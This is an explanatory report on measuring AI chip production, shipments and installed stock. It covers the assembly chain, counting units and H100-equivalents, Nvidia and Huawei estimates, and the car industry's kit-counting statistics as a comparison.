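# Measuring the production and shipment of AI chips and servers

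## How AI chips become computers, and what a count is for

An AI chip is an integrated circuit built for training or running AI models. Large AI systems need thousands of these chips working together in data centres, so governments and researchers want to know how many chips manufacturers make, where the chips go and who holds them. The public data can be fragmented and incomplete, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, fills the gaps with estimates based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press reports.

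AI chips are hard to count because they change form during production. A processor designed by Nvidia, which dominates the market, leaves one factory as part of a silicon wafer, another as a sealed component and a third as part of a circuit board. It may reach its user inside a cabinet with 71 others, and it can cross a border in any of these forms.

### From wafer to cluster

Chip manufacturing starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds the circuits on it in layers, depositing material, printing a pattern with ultraviolet light and etching away what the pattern leaves exposed. This takes hundreds of steps, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The company that designs a chip often owns no fab and instead uses a foundry, a firm that manufactures to other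 companies' designs. Nvidia's wafers come from foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung, according to its annual report for fiscal 2026.

A finished wafer carries a grid of identical circuits and can be shipped whole. TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, made the first American wafer of Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia processors, and Nvidia celebrated the event in *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*. But the wafer still had to go to Taiwan to be made into usable chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S* pointed out.

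After fabrication, the wafer typically goes to a different facility, where machines saw it into rectangles called dies. Each die is a single piece of silicon, and the die that does the computing is the logic die. One wafer gives dozens of usable AI dies, but many others fail their tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the group's estimates of component use, puts the yield (the share of dies that work) at 50 to 85 percent for advanced processes, and lower for larger dies. Good dies can move straight to the next step or go into storage, where a stockpile of them is called a die bank.

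Memory comes from other factories. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacked memory dies joined by vertical connections. Nvidia buys its memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. A finished stack is a separate product that one firm can sell to another long before it becomes part of a chip.

Packaging combines the logic and the memory. In TSMC's CoWoS process, the dies sit side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon whose dense wiring carries data between them. A Blackwell processor joins two logic dies and eight memory stacks this way. Specialist firms also package and test chips, and Nvidia has named two of them, Amkor and SPIL, as partners for that work in Arizona. After assembly, the packager runs a final functional test and a "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages. A component that passes is a package and can go to a server maker anywhere in the world.

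People use the word "chip" for both the die and the package, as Epoch AI warns in a comparison of Nvidia with the Chinese company Huawei. From here on it means the package. Die and package counts can differ widely. If a fab makes 250 logic dies and 80 percent work, it has 200 good dies, enough to start 100 packages of two dies each. If 95 percent of those packages survive packaging, the result is 95 chips. The five failed packages also waste their good dies and memory. Counting visible memory stacks can also mislead. The board of an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2024, shows six stacks around the processor, but IAPS notes that the common versions ship with only five enabled.

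A package needs power, cooling and a connection to other components before it can work. An assembler mounts it on a printed circuit board. The board may be enclosed in a casing to make an accelerator, which is installed in a server, or left uncased as a module that fits directly onto a server's main board. Some modules carry several processors. Nvidia's GB200 module, for example, holds two graphics processing units (GPUs, Nvidia's AI chips) and one central processor (CPU). Contractors such as Hon Hai (also known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble Nvidia's final products.

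Boards and modules go into servers, which are complete computers, and servers go into racks, the cabinets that stand in rows in a data centre. In the newest designs, the server is a smaller unit, a tray that slides into the rack and depends on it. According to a company blog post by IntuitionLabs, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 18 trays with two modules each, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A buyer may receive the rack whole or in pieces, as Nvidia says its data-centre hardware is typically delivered as "rack-scale systems, subsystems, or modules".

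A cluster is a set of racks networked into one machine, and it is assembled only on site. The number of racks is a poor guide to the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) describes a 40-rack cluster of the generation after Blackwell that contains 1,152 GPUs. At 72 to a rack, those GPUs fill 16 racks. The other 24 hold networking, storage, CPUs and a separate kind of AI chip for running models. Multiplying all 40 racks by 72 would therefore give 2,880 GPUs, two and a half times the actual number. The same cluster contains nearly 20,000 Nvidia dies.

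### The decisions that rest on a count

Compute governance is the attempt to steer how people develop and use AI by measuring, allocating or restricting computing power. Its advocates favour controlling hardware because officials can find, count and withhold physical chips, whereas anyone with access to data, algorithms or trained models can copy them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make this argument most fully in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, adding that a few firms dominate the key steps of production, which makes counting easier. They also concede that the amount of computing behind a model is only a rough proxy for what it can do.

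The most immediate use of a count is in enforcing export licences. In February 2026 the US government licensed Nvidia to ship "small amounts" of its H200 chip to specific customers in China, and that limit can be enforced only if somebody counts the chips each customer receives.

Comparing countries' computing capacity requires totals. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, a measure of computing capacity that adjusts for differences in chip performance, it estimates that Huawei's total will be under 4 percent of Nvidia's. These totals give little indication of where the capacity will be, since Nvidia sells to customers in many countries, so a national estimate also requires tracing chips to their buyers.

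Forecasters use the same numbers but care more about the rate of change. Sastry and colleagues propose that governments use public information about quantities of compute to estimate which developers could build which systems, now and in the future. The output of fabs and packaging lines is an early signal for these estimates, because wafers made today end up in servers months later.

Enforcing limits on large training clusters is the most demanding use of a chip count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require its parties to locate and inventory their larger groups of AI chips within 120 days, gather them in monitored facilities and give at least 14 days' notice before moving any. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry to which chipmakers would report production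 volumes, specifications and sales. Inspectors would compare the entries with fab logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large users. An estimate that misses one chip in twenty is accurate enough to establish that Nvidia outproduces Huawei, but under a treaty the missing chips might be in a hidden cluster.

### Made, shipped, installed, running

A count of AI chips can measure at least four things. Production is the number of packages that makers complete in a period, and shipments are the number they deliver in a period. Installed stock is the number in place and in working order at a given date, regardless of when they were made. Operating capacity is the part of that stock that has power, cooling and a network and is available for work. Production and shipments are flows over a period, while installed stock and operating capacity are levels at a given date.

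A hypothetical maker starts from nothing. In its first year it completes 100 packages and ships 90, leaving ten in its warehouse at year's end. Customers have installed 80 of the 90, and the rest are in transit or in crates at a server factory. Ten of the 80 are in a hall that has no electricity yet, so 70 are running. In the second year the maker completes another 100 and ships 105, taking the other five from its warehouse. Customers install 110 and lose five to breakdowns.

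| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Made during the year | 100 | 100 |
| Shipped during the year | 90 | 105 |
| Installed stock at year's end | 80 | 185 |
| Running at year's end | 70 | 170 |

Every figure in the table is correct, and a newspaper could report any of them as "the number of AI chips". Shipments can also exceed production, as they did in the second year. Of the 200 chips, 185 are in place, five are in the warehouse, five are on their way and five are broken.

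Production and shipments differ partly because of timing. Epoch AI assumes that a fab completes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the finished chip ships, and that the chip enters packaging about eight weeks before, so much of what companies sell in spring was made from wafers finished in winter. Unsold goods also account for some of the gap. NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing, shows inventories rising from $21.4 billion on 25 January 2026 to $25.8 billion on 26 April. These figures can't be converted directly into a number of chips, because they cover all of Nvidia's business lines and include raw materials and half-made goods. Only $8.8 billion of the January figure was finished products. Epoch AI also cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese buyers whom it could not yet supply. A count of 2025 sales would miss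 those chips.

Shipments differ from installations because the buyer is often another manufacturer. Nvidia's direct buyers include board makers, distributors and firms that build servers for others. Nvidia's *Segment Information* estimates that 76 percent of the company's fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe. A sale to a Taiwanese assembler is therefore weak evidence of a computer in Taiwan, and the chips may not yet be part of any computer when they are sold. Researchers still use shipments to approximate the stock of chips because they can estimate shipments. Epoch AI's data explorer, which the group presents as the most complete public picture of the global stock, covers chips "sold or delivered". Shipments added up over several years approximate the stock reasonably well, but they tend to overstate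 it because some older chips have failed and some delivered chips are still waiting for a building to house them.

An AI chip needs other equipment to run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that an inspector can see that chips are not in use if they are stacked on a table with no rack, cooling or network. A treaty would still have to count them, because their owner could reinstall them. The draft agreement also treats broken and surplus chips as functional until officials certify their destruction. By that rule, the total at the end of the second year is 200 chips, although only 170 are running.

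### Double counting and omission

Double counting is recording one product twice, and omission is not recording it at all. Both happen with goods of any kind, but they are hard to avoid when a product ships in parts, as car makers know from exporting vehicles as kits.

Suppose a factory in one country exports 72 packaged AI chips. A firm in a second country builds them into 18 trays and exports those to a third, where an integrator fits them into a rack and sends it to a data centre in a fourth. Three countries have each truthfully reported exports containing 72 AI chips, so someone who adds the reports together gets 216. A researcher who looks only for items described as chips would miss all 72 in the fourth country, because its import records show one rack and no chips.

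The Arizona wafers create the same problem for production counts. If the United States counts a chip when the wafer leaves the fab, and Taiwan counts it when the package passes its final test, both national totals include the same chip. If instead the United States counts only finished packages and Taiwan counts only chips made from its own wafers, neither total includes it. Each rule is sensible on its own, and the errors come from combining totals that use different rules.

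Researchers also face this choice within a single company's accounts. When Epoch AI estimates how many components AMD, a rival of Nvidia, used in 2025, it leaves out the half-finished goods on AMD's books, because most of them ship in the following quarter and would be counted twice. It adds finished chips that were still unsold after that quarter, since no shipment figure includes them. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and Epoch AI assumes in its analysis of supply-chain constraints that these chips go straight into use. It acknowledges that the result is probably a slight underestimate because it leaves out stored materials and chips still in production.

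The same product can be missed by one count and counted twice by another. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C, its most capable AI chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and that Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of such parts. A count of finished AI chips entering China would have missed every 910C because the foreign silicon arrived as components. Adding TSMC's output of those dies to Huawei's output of chips would count the same processors twice.

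## Choosing a unit: dies, packages, racks and computing capacity

One Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack can count as 1 unit or as many as 576, depending on the level of assembly counted. Nvidia calls the module that holds two GPUs a "superchip."

| Unit | Number in one rack | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | 1 | |
| Compute tray | 18 | |
| Superchip | 36 | 18 × 2 |
| GPU package | 72 | 36 × 2 |
| Logic die | 144 | 72 × 2 |
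| Memory stack | 576 | 72 × 8 |

All six figures are correct, and there are other ways to count the contents of the rack. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), a preview of Nvidia's coming products from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 12 memory dies in each stack of the later GB300 version, or 6,912 in a rack. The rack also contains CPUs and several trays of network switches, so a figure for "trays" or "chips" is ambiguous unless it states which kind it counts.

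The conversion factors in the table hold for this product only. Racks vary the most. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 chips over 16 racks, an average of 24 per rack, so counting racks would equate one CloudMatrix with 16 NVL72s. Dies vary in size. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Both chips count as two dies, although the second contains 40 percent less logic silicon. It can also be unclear which dies to include. Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, has two large computing dies and two smaller ones that handle communication, and Nvidia does not count the smaller pair.

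The package is usually the most practical unit for counting hardware. It is the first form in which the product works as a chip, and it still counts as one unit when the next generation puts more dies inside it. But a researcher who counts packages has to convert figures given in other units, including some of Nvidia's own.

### Nvidia's changes of unit

In March 2025, at its GTC conference, Nvidia announced that it would start naming its racks by the number of GPU dies they hold. Until then it had counted GPU packages, so NVL72 meant 72 packages. Chief executive Jensen Huang apologised on stage for the change, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU*. He explained that each Blackwell package contains two GPUs, and that rack names would reflect this from Rubin onwards. The first Rubin rack was therefore named the NVL144, although it would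 hold 72 packages like its predecessor.

Patel and colleagues called this the third rule of "Jensen math" and predicted that it would need constant clarification. The next product in the plan, the Rubin Ultra NVL576, was to have 144 packages with four computing dies each. That is twice as many packages and four times as many dies as in an NVL72, though a buyer going by the names might have expected eight times as many GPUs.

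Nvidia reversed the decision in 2026 and renamed the Rubin rack NVL72. An NVL144 in a 2025 document is therefore the same machine as a Rubin NVL72 in a 2026 document. Anyone who converts both names into chips by the same rule will count twice as many chips for the NVL144.

Hardware plans can also change. Patel and colleagues gave Rubin Ultra four computing dies and 16 memory stacks, but in 2026 Epoch AI assumed the same amount of logic as an ordinary Rubin and eight stacks. Converting dies into packages requires the specification of the chip that Nvidia actually ships, because the number of dies per package in a roadmap may be off by a factor of two.

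The change of unit also affected sales figures. In October 2025 Huang presented a slide that put Nvidia's shipments outside China at 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs. According to the slide's small print, Blackwell and Rubin have two GPUs per chip. Epoch AI therefore reads the 6 million as dies, which makes 3 million packages. Hopper chips have one logic die each, so their figure is the same in either unit. On that reading, Nvidia shipped 50% more Blackwell than Hopper counted in dies, but 25% less counted in packages.

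Epoch AI's separate estimate, derived from Nvidia's revenue, supports this reading. It puts the total at 2.54 million Blackwell packages by the same date, about 15 percent below 3 million and less than half of 6 million. Epoch AI also rules out the explanation that Huang was counting the two GPUs on each superchip, because those are separate packages and an ordinary count would already include both.

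### Counting by the piece

Official production statistics often use a much cruder unit. China's National Bureau of Statistics reports the country's monthly output of integrated circuits in pieces, with totals in the tens of billions. A washing machine controller and a processor for training AI models each count as one piece.

Suppose the figure for one month is 40 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, produced 800,000 of them in all of 2025. Even if they had all left the factory in that month and the bureau had counted each as a single piece, they would have been one piece in 50,000. Huawei could double its output without visibly changing the statistic, while a one percent rise in the total from sales of simple controllers would add 400 million pieces. The monthly figure may be useful for following the chip industry as a whole, but it doesn't show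 whether AI capacity is rising or falling.

The same distortion appears on a smaller scale in the accounts of Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs AI chips. Cambricon sold 117,436 units of all kinds in 2025, up from roughly 39,000 in 2024. Epoch AI attributes about 13,900 of the 2024 units to small chips for embedded devices, which made up more than a third of units but about half a percent of revenue. When Epoch AI excludes these chips from both years, sales of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's chip for data centres, rise more than fourfold, from about 25,000 to 110,000, while total unit sales tripled.

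Leaving out the small chips solves only part of the problem, because the remaining AI chips also differ widely in performance. Statisticians who measure shipbuilding have a similar problem, and they weight each ship by the work that goes into building it. For AI chips, the usual weight is rated calculation speed.

### From rated speed to H100-equivalents

Manufacturers rate an AI chip by the number of arithmetic operations it can perform per second, usually in trillions. Each rating applies to one number format. A 16-bit format stores each number in 16 binary digits. Shorter formats, such as 8-bit and 4-bit, are less precise but allow faster arithmetic. On most chips, halving the number of bits doubles the number of operations per second.

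The US government's measure for export control, total processing performance (TPP), allows for this by multiplying the two:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation

H100-equivalents express a similar comparison as a ratio. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind many public estimates, uses 8-bit ratings:

H100e per chip = the chip's 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's 8-bit operations per second

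Multiplying the result by the number of chips gives the total capacity of a shipment or fleet. Epoch AI chose the H100 as its yardstick because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and most people find a count of familiar chips easier to grasp than a count of operations.

Both measures use dense ratings, which assume that the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia's headline figures often assume "sparse" data, in which two of every four numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. According to Patel and colleagues, nobody uses this feature in practice. Assuming sparsity doubles the H100's 16-bit rating from 989 trillion operations per second to about 1,979 trillion, so mistaking the sparse rating for a dense one overstates the chip's capacity twofold. The H100's dense 8-bit rating is also 1,979 trillion, so readers can't tell from the number alone which rating a specification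 sheet gives.

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, which is its dense 8-bit rating of 1,979 trillion operations per second multiplied by 8. Multiplying its 16-bit rating of 989.4 trillion by 16 gives 15,830, and the difference is due to rounding. The H100 is one H100e by definition.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China with much lower performance, to comply with US export limits. Epoch AI cites a report by the brokerage Bernstein that puts the chip's TPP at 2,368. Dividing by 8 gives 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and dividing that by the H100's 1,979 gives 0.15 H100e. Analysts quoted by Reuters estimated that Nvidia shipped about one million H20s in 2024. That many H20s would have the computing capacity of about 150,000 H100s.

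SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the Blackwell B200 at 9,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 36,000. At 8 bits it performs half as many operations, 4,500 trillion per second, or 2.27 H100e. Epoch AI notes that the processor is rated about 10 percent higher in a GB200 system, which brings it to 2.5 H100e. The NVL72 rack in the first table has 72 of these processors, so its capacity is about 180 H100e.

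The specification of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 is uncertain, so its H100e value depends on the source. Epoch AI uses a press report of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which works out to 0.26 H100e. The Bernstein report gives a TPP of 4,493, which is 0.28 times the H100's. A slide reportedly from a talk by Cambricon's co-founder lists 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 0.35 times the H100's 16-bit rating.

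| Chip | Specification used | TPP | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion at 8 bits | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| H20 | Reported TPP | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| B200 | 9,000 trillion at 4 bits | 36,000 | 2.27 |
| B200 in a GB200 system | 10 percent more than the B200 | 39,600 | 2.50 |
| Siyuan 590 | 512 trillion at 8 bits | 4,096 | 0.26 |
| Siyuan 590 | Reported TPP | 4,493 | 0.28 |
| Siyuan 590 | 345 trillion at 16 bits | 5,520 | 0.35 |

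Cambricon sold roughly 110,000 Siyuan 590s in 2025, equivalent to about 28,500 H100e by the lowest specification and 38,400 by the highest. The higher total is about a third larger than the lower one, and even a perfect count of the chips would not narrow that gap. Epoch AI prefers the lowest figure partly because other reports put the Siyuan 590 at about 80 percent of the performance of the A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100. The A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so 80 percent would be about 500 trillion.

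### How the number format changes the ranking

Epoch AI uses 8-bit ratings because it believes that 8-bit formats are now widely used to run models and to train them at the major AI companies. It says the choice rarely matters, because halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. When a chip follows this pattern, TPP and H100-equivalents give the same ratio to the H100, as they do for the B200, but several important chips don't follow it.

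Whether Huawei's 910C or its newer Ascend 950 is faster depends on the number format. The 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but has no native support for FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format that Epoch AI uses for the H100. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 2,000 trillion in the 4-bit format FP4. If its 16-bit speed is half its FP8 speed, as is usual, the 910C is about 60 percent faster at 16 bits. The 950 is faster at 4 bits, because the 910C has to use a longer format, and even its 8-bit integer speed, which Epoch AI assumes to be at most 1,600 trillion, is below the 950's 2,000 trillion.

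The H100 is also twice as fast as Huawei's 950 at 8 bits but slightly slower for a model stored in 4-bit numbers. Because the H100 has no native 4-bit arithmetic, it can run such a model only at its 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,000 trillion for the 950.

A count in H100e depends on how missing number formats are handled, such as FP8 on the 910C. Epoch AI compares the two chips' 16-bit speeds, which gives about 0.8 H100e for the 910C. Comparing the 910C's 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed would give 0.4. The 16-bit comparison seems the fairer measure of the 910C's general ability, but it overstates the chip's capacity for work that runs in FP8.

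The choice of number format also affects how much computing capacity per chip appears to grow between generations. The B300, Nvidia's update of the B200, performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, 50% more than the B200. Patel and colleagues explain that Nvidia removed many of the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific computing needs, to make room for more 4-bit and 6-bit circuits. An 8-bit measure therefore probably misses most of the improvement, while TPP calculated from the 4-bit rating rises from 36,000 to 54,000.

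### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 shows how much the choice of unit can matter. It puts Huawei at 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia at 5.9 million, so Huawei's total is about a quarter of Nvidia's. In computing capacity, Huawei's total is under 4 percent of Nvidia's, at 0.88 million H100e against 23 million. The gap is wider in capacity because the average Huawei chip in the forecast is worth about 0.6 H100e and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9.

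The 1.5 million Huawei chips in the forecast consist of 430,000 910Cs and 1.07 million 950s, a split that Epoch AI infers from the memory available to Huawei. At 780 trillion 16-bit operations, the lower of its published ratings, a 910C is worth 0.79 H100e, so the 910Cs total about 340,000 H100e. The 950s, at 0.51 each, add about 540,000. If the 910C counted as only 0.4, Huawei's total would fall to about 0.71 million H100e and its output to 3 percent of Nvidia's. How the missing format is treated therefore changes Huawei's total by a fifth but has almost no effect on the comparison with Nvidia.

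Nvidia's total is uncertain because it depends on the timing of Rubin. If each of the 5.9 million chips had the 2.5 H100e of a GB200 processor, the total would be less than 15 million H100e. Most of the remaining 8 million H100e has to come from Rubin, which is much faster, and Epoch AI noted in the autumn that Nvidia had not recognised any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July. A long delay could raise Huawei's output to about 6 percent of Nvidia's even if Huawei made no more chips, and 6 percent is also the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Even then, the gap in capacity would be about four times as wide as the gap in units.

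Memory stacks would be an even worse unit for this comparison. Half of Huawei's chips in the forecast, or 750,000 units, are a version called the 950PR, which probably uses a cheaper kind of memory instead of HBM.

### What rated capacity leaves out

H100-equivalents measure how much a chip could calculate if it never had to wait for data. In practice, memory often delivers data more slowly than the chip can process it. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole input at once, a stage called prefill that keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer piece by piece, a stage called decode. For each new piece, the chip must read the model and the earlier text from memory again, so decoding speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second.

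Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same computing dies, so both count as the same number of H100-equivalents. The 950PR, which Huawei designed for prefill, has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, and the 950DT has 4. The 950DT may be worth more than twice as much as the 950PR for decoding, but a total in H100-equivalents doesn't reflect this difference. The same problem affects the H100 and the H200, which differ mainly in memory. SemiAnalysis lists 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 and 4.8 for the H200.

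Bandwidth can also change a comparison between countries. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT. At those prices, the B300 offers more than three times as many 4-bit operations per dollar as the 950DT, but the same bandwidth per dollar.

Large models run on many chips at once, so the connections between chips matter as well. A Blackwell processor can send about 900 gigabytes per second to its neighbours and a 910C about 400. (Nvidia advertises 1,800 because it counts data both sent and received.) Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. At about 0.8 H100e per chip, the 384 chips of a CloudMatrix come to roughly 300 H100e, more than the 180 of an NVL72. But this total doesn't reflect the connections, and would be the same if Huawei sold the chips in 48 separate servers that could barely communicate with each other.

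Software can make more difference than a generation of hardware. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements of a GB300 rack running a model with two programs for serving users. Each GPU produced 1,920 tokens (word fragments) per second with one program and 9,228 with the other, nearly five times as many, at about the same speed for each user. The rack's H100e was the same in both tests. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI thinks the real gap between the two companies' chips is probably wider than the rated one.

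Utilisation, the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves over time, is lower still in many settings. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, whose arithmetic units spend part of the time waiting for data from elsewhere in the cluster. A chip in a data centre without power still counts at its full H100e rating, even though its utilisation is zero.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an alternative measure for AI agents, the Inference Performance Index. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works through long tasks in many steps. It assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and about 1,000 new ones, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

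Measuring capacity with an inference index gives sharply different results from counting H100-equivalents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by a year earlier. Inference capacity grew 4.6 times, but 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. A GB300 processor scores eight times as high on the index as an H200. Blackwell chips accounted for about 73 percent of the world's capacity by the index and 50 percent by 8-bit operations.

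The index is still calculated from specifications and ignores software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, the Chinese Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. The index is also specific to one workload, and assuming a different text length would change the scores. H100-equivalents are still better for a general total, since they require only one published number per chip and don't depend on a guess about how people will use it, but they are probably misleading for forecasting how many AI agents a country could run.

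### The world total

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips totalling about 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, more than half of that in 2025. Its first published total was "more than 15 million", which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI has continued to revise the data, and its *AI chips* page lists an update on 24 November 2026.

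The total for 2026 is certainly much higher. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, which implies a rise from about 7 million to 20 million H100e. At a constant growth rate, the stock would have reached about 12 million in mid-2025. Multiplying this by Li's growth factor of 2.6 gives about 30 million for mid-2026. This extrapolation uses rounded figures and could easily be off by several million.

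Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Part of that growth comes from better chips and would not appear in a count of chips. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of TPUs, the AI chips Google develops with Broadcom, rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100e.

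ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* gives a November 2026 figure of 15.8 million H100 equivalents in use at the biggest known AI data centres. This covers the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks and omits chips in smaller or unknown facilities and those awaiting installation. The January total of 15 million measures something else, and the two figures are close only by coincidence.

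The world total is also uncertain. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals for individual chips span a factor of about two, and the designers it leaves out, such as Intel and Microsoft, may account for up to a tenth of the world's capacity. Confusing units could cause a larger error than either. A researcher who mistook Huang's 6 million Blackwell dies for packages, at 2.5 H100e each, would overstate Nvidia's capacity by 7.5 million H100e, more than a third of the world total at the end of 2025.

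## How the car industry counts vehicles shipped as kits

A car kit is a set of parts that a carmaker ships to another country for assembly. A completely knocked-down (CKD) kit contains a fully dismantled car, and the receiving plant welds and paints the body before fitting the components. A semi-knocked-down (SKD) kit contains a nearly finished car in a few large sections, so the plant has much less work to do. A car that leaves the factory whole is called "completely built up" (CBU). The Chinese carmaker BYD assembles cars mainly from SKD kits at its plant in Camaçari, Brazil, according to the newspaper report *Anfavea* (O Povo, 2026).

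Carmakers often ship kits to pay less tax. Brazil's import duty on vehicles is 35 percent, according to an Anfavea statement in SteelOrbis' *Brazil's auto production falls 5.1 percent in October amid Chinese competition* (2026). But in mid-2025 the government let companies import an extra $463 million worth of dismantled electric and hybrid vehicles duty-free through January 2026. Some governments also give tax breaks for local assembly jobs, or buy buses and trains only from firms that build them locally.

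Kits also let a company start production before it has a complete factory. BYD assembled about 25,000 cars at Camaçari in the plant's first months, while it was still building its stamping, welding and painting lines, according to The Business Times' *BYD shifts to local parts in Brazil factory in bid for market leadership* (2026). A carmaker can even do without its own factory. *BYD Malaysia appoints Inokom for CKD vehicle assembly* (Vimal, 2026) reports that BYD has hired a local firm, Inokom, to assemble its CKD kits in Malaysia.

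When a car is shipped as a kit, both countries could reasonably count it as their own production. The exporting country made most of the parts, but the car became a working vehicle in the country that assembled it.

### Two limits on the world total

The International Organization of Motor Vehicle Manufacturers (OICA) compiles world statistics from figures that national trade associations send it. According to OICA's *Production Statistics*, the associations distinguish between the production of built-up vehicles and the assembly of kits whose parts come from another country, but they differ on whether production includes the kits that their countries' factories export.

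OICA's *1998 Foreword*, the introduction to that year's statistics, explains that the true world total lies between two limits. Production without assembly gives the minimum, because it misses the kits that exporting countries left out of their figures. Adding all assembly gives too high a total, because some kits are already in the exporters' production figures.

Suppose country A builds 1 million complete cars and exports 200,000 kits to country B. Country B assembles all the kits and builds 300,000 cars of its own, so the two countries together have produced 1.5 million working cars.

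| Counting rule | Country A | Country B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country counts the kits | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Both countries count the kits | 1,200,000 | 500,000 | 1,700,000 |
| Only the country of manufacture counts them | 1,200,000 | 300,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Only the country of final assembly counts them | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |

The total is correct whenever exactly one country counts each kit, but the national figures depend on which country counts it. Country B's output is two thirds higher under the final-assembly rule than under the country-of-manufacture rule.

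In practice, an exporting country may count only some of its kits. If A counts 100,000 of its 200,000 kits as production, total production is 1.4 million without B's assembly and 1.6 million with it. The true total, 1.5 million, happens to be halfway between the two. But if A counts 150,000, the limits become 1.45 and 1.65 million, and the midpoint is 50,000 too high. A statistician therefore has to find out how many kits the exporters have already counted rather than take the average.

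### The change to final assembly

In 1998, OICA addressed this by examining the production data for each vehicle to identify where the finished product was built. In the example, this means finding out which models A ships as kits and crediting those cars to B. Brand names make this harder because one company sometimes sells cars that another designed and built. Where the trade associations' statistics did not show such production, OICA credited it to the company that had designed and built the cars.

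Crediting every car to its country of final assembly simplifies the count, but switching to this rule makes new figures not directly comparable with older ones. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *World Motor Vehicle Production, Selected Countries*, a US government table, credits vehicles to the country of manufacture before 2000 and to the country of final assembly from 2000 onwards. The bureau changed the rule to conform with OICA's practice, and it warns that the switch explains the sudden change in some countries' trends between 1999 and 2000.

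If A and B had made the same switch, A's output would have fallen by 17 percent and B's would have risen by 67 percent, with no change at any factory. Their combined output would have stayed at 1.5 million, so checking the world total would not have revealed the break.

The Korea Automobile Manufacturers Association (KAMA) left kit assembly out of its world table through 1997 and included it from 1998, according to the Korean notes to its *World Motor Vehicle Production by Type & Region*. The table shows world output growing by 1.6 percent in 1998, from 53.6 to 54.4 million vehicles. Because only the 1998 figure includes kit assembly, actual output may have been flat or fallen. KAMA also warns that the table counts some kits twice.

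Brazil removed kits from its production figures at the start of 2010. The national statistics office, IBGE, reports in *Veículos de autopropulsão, com indicação da produção e da exportação* that the country produced 2,549,595 vehicles in 2024, excluding completely knocked down (CKD) vehicles. The exclusion evidently applies to exported kits. For March 2024, Anfavea reported production of 195,751 vehicles and listed 1,023 exported truck and bus kits separately, according to MarkLines' *Brazil* (2024).

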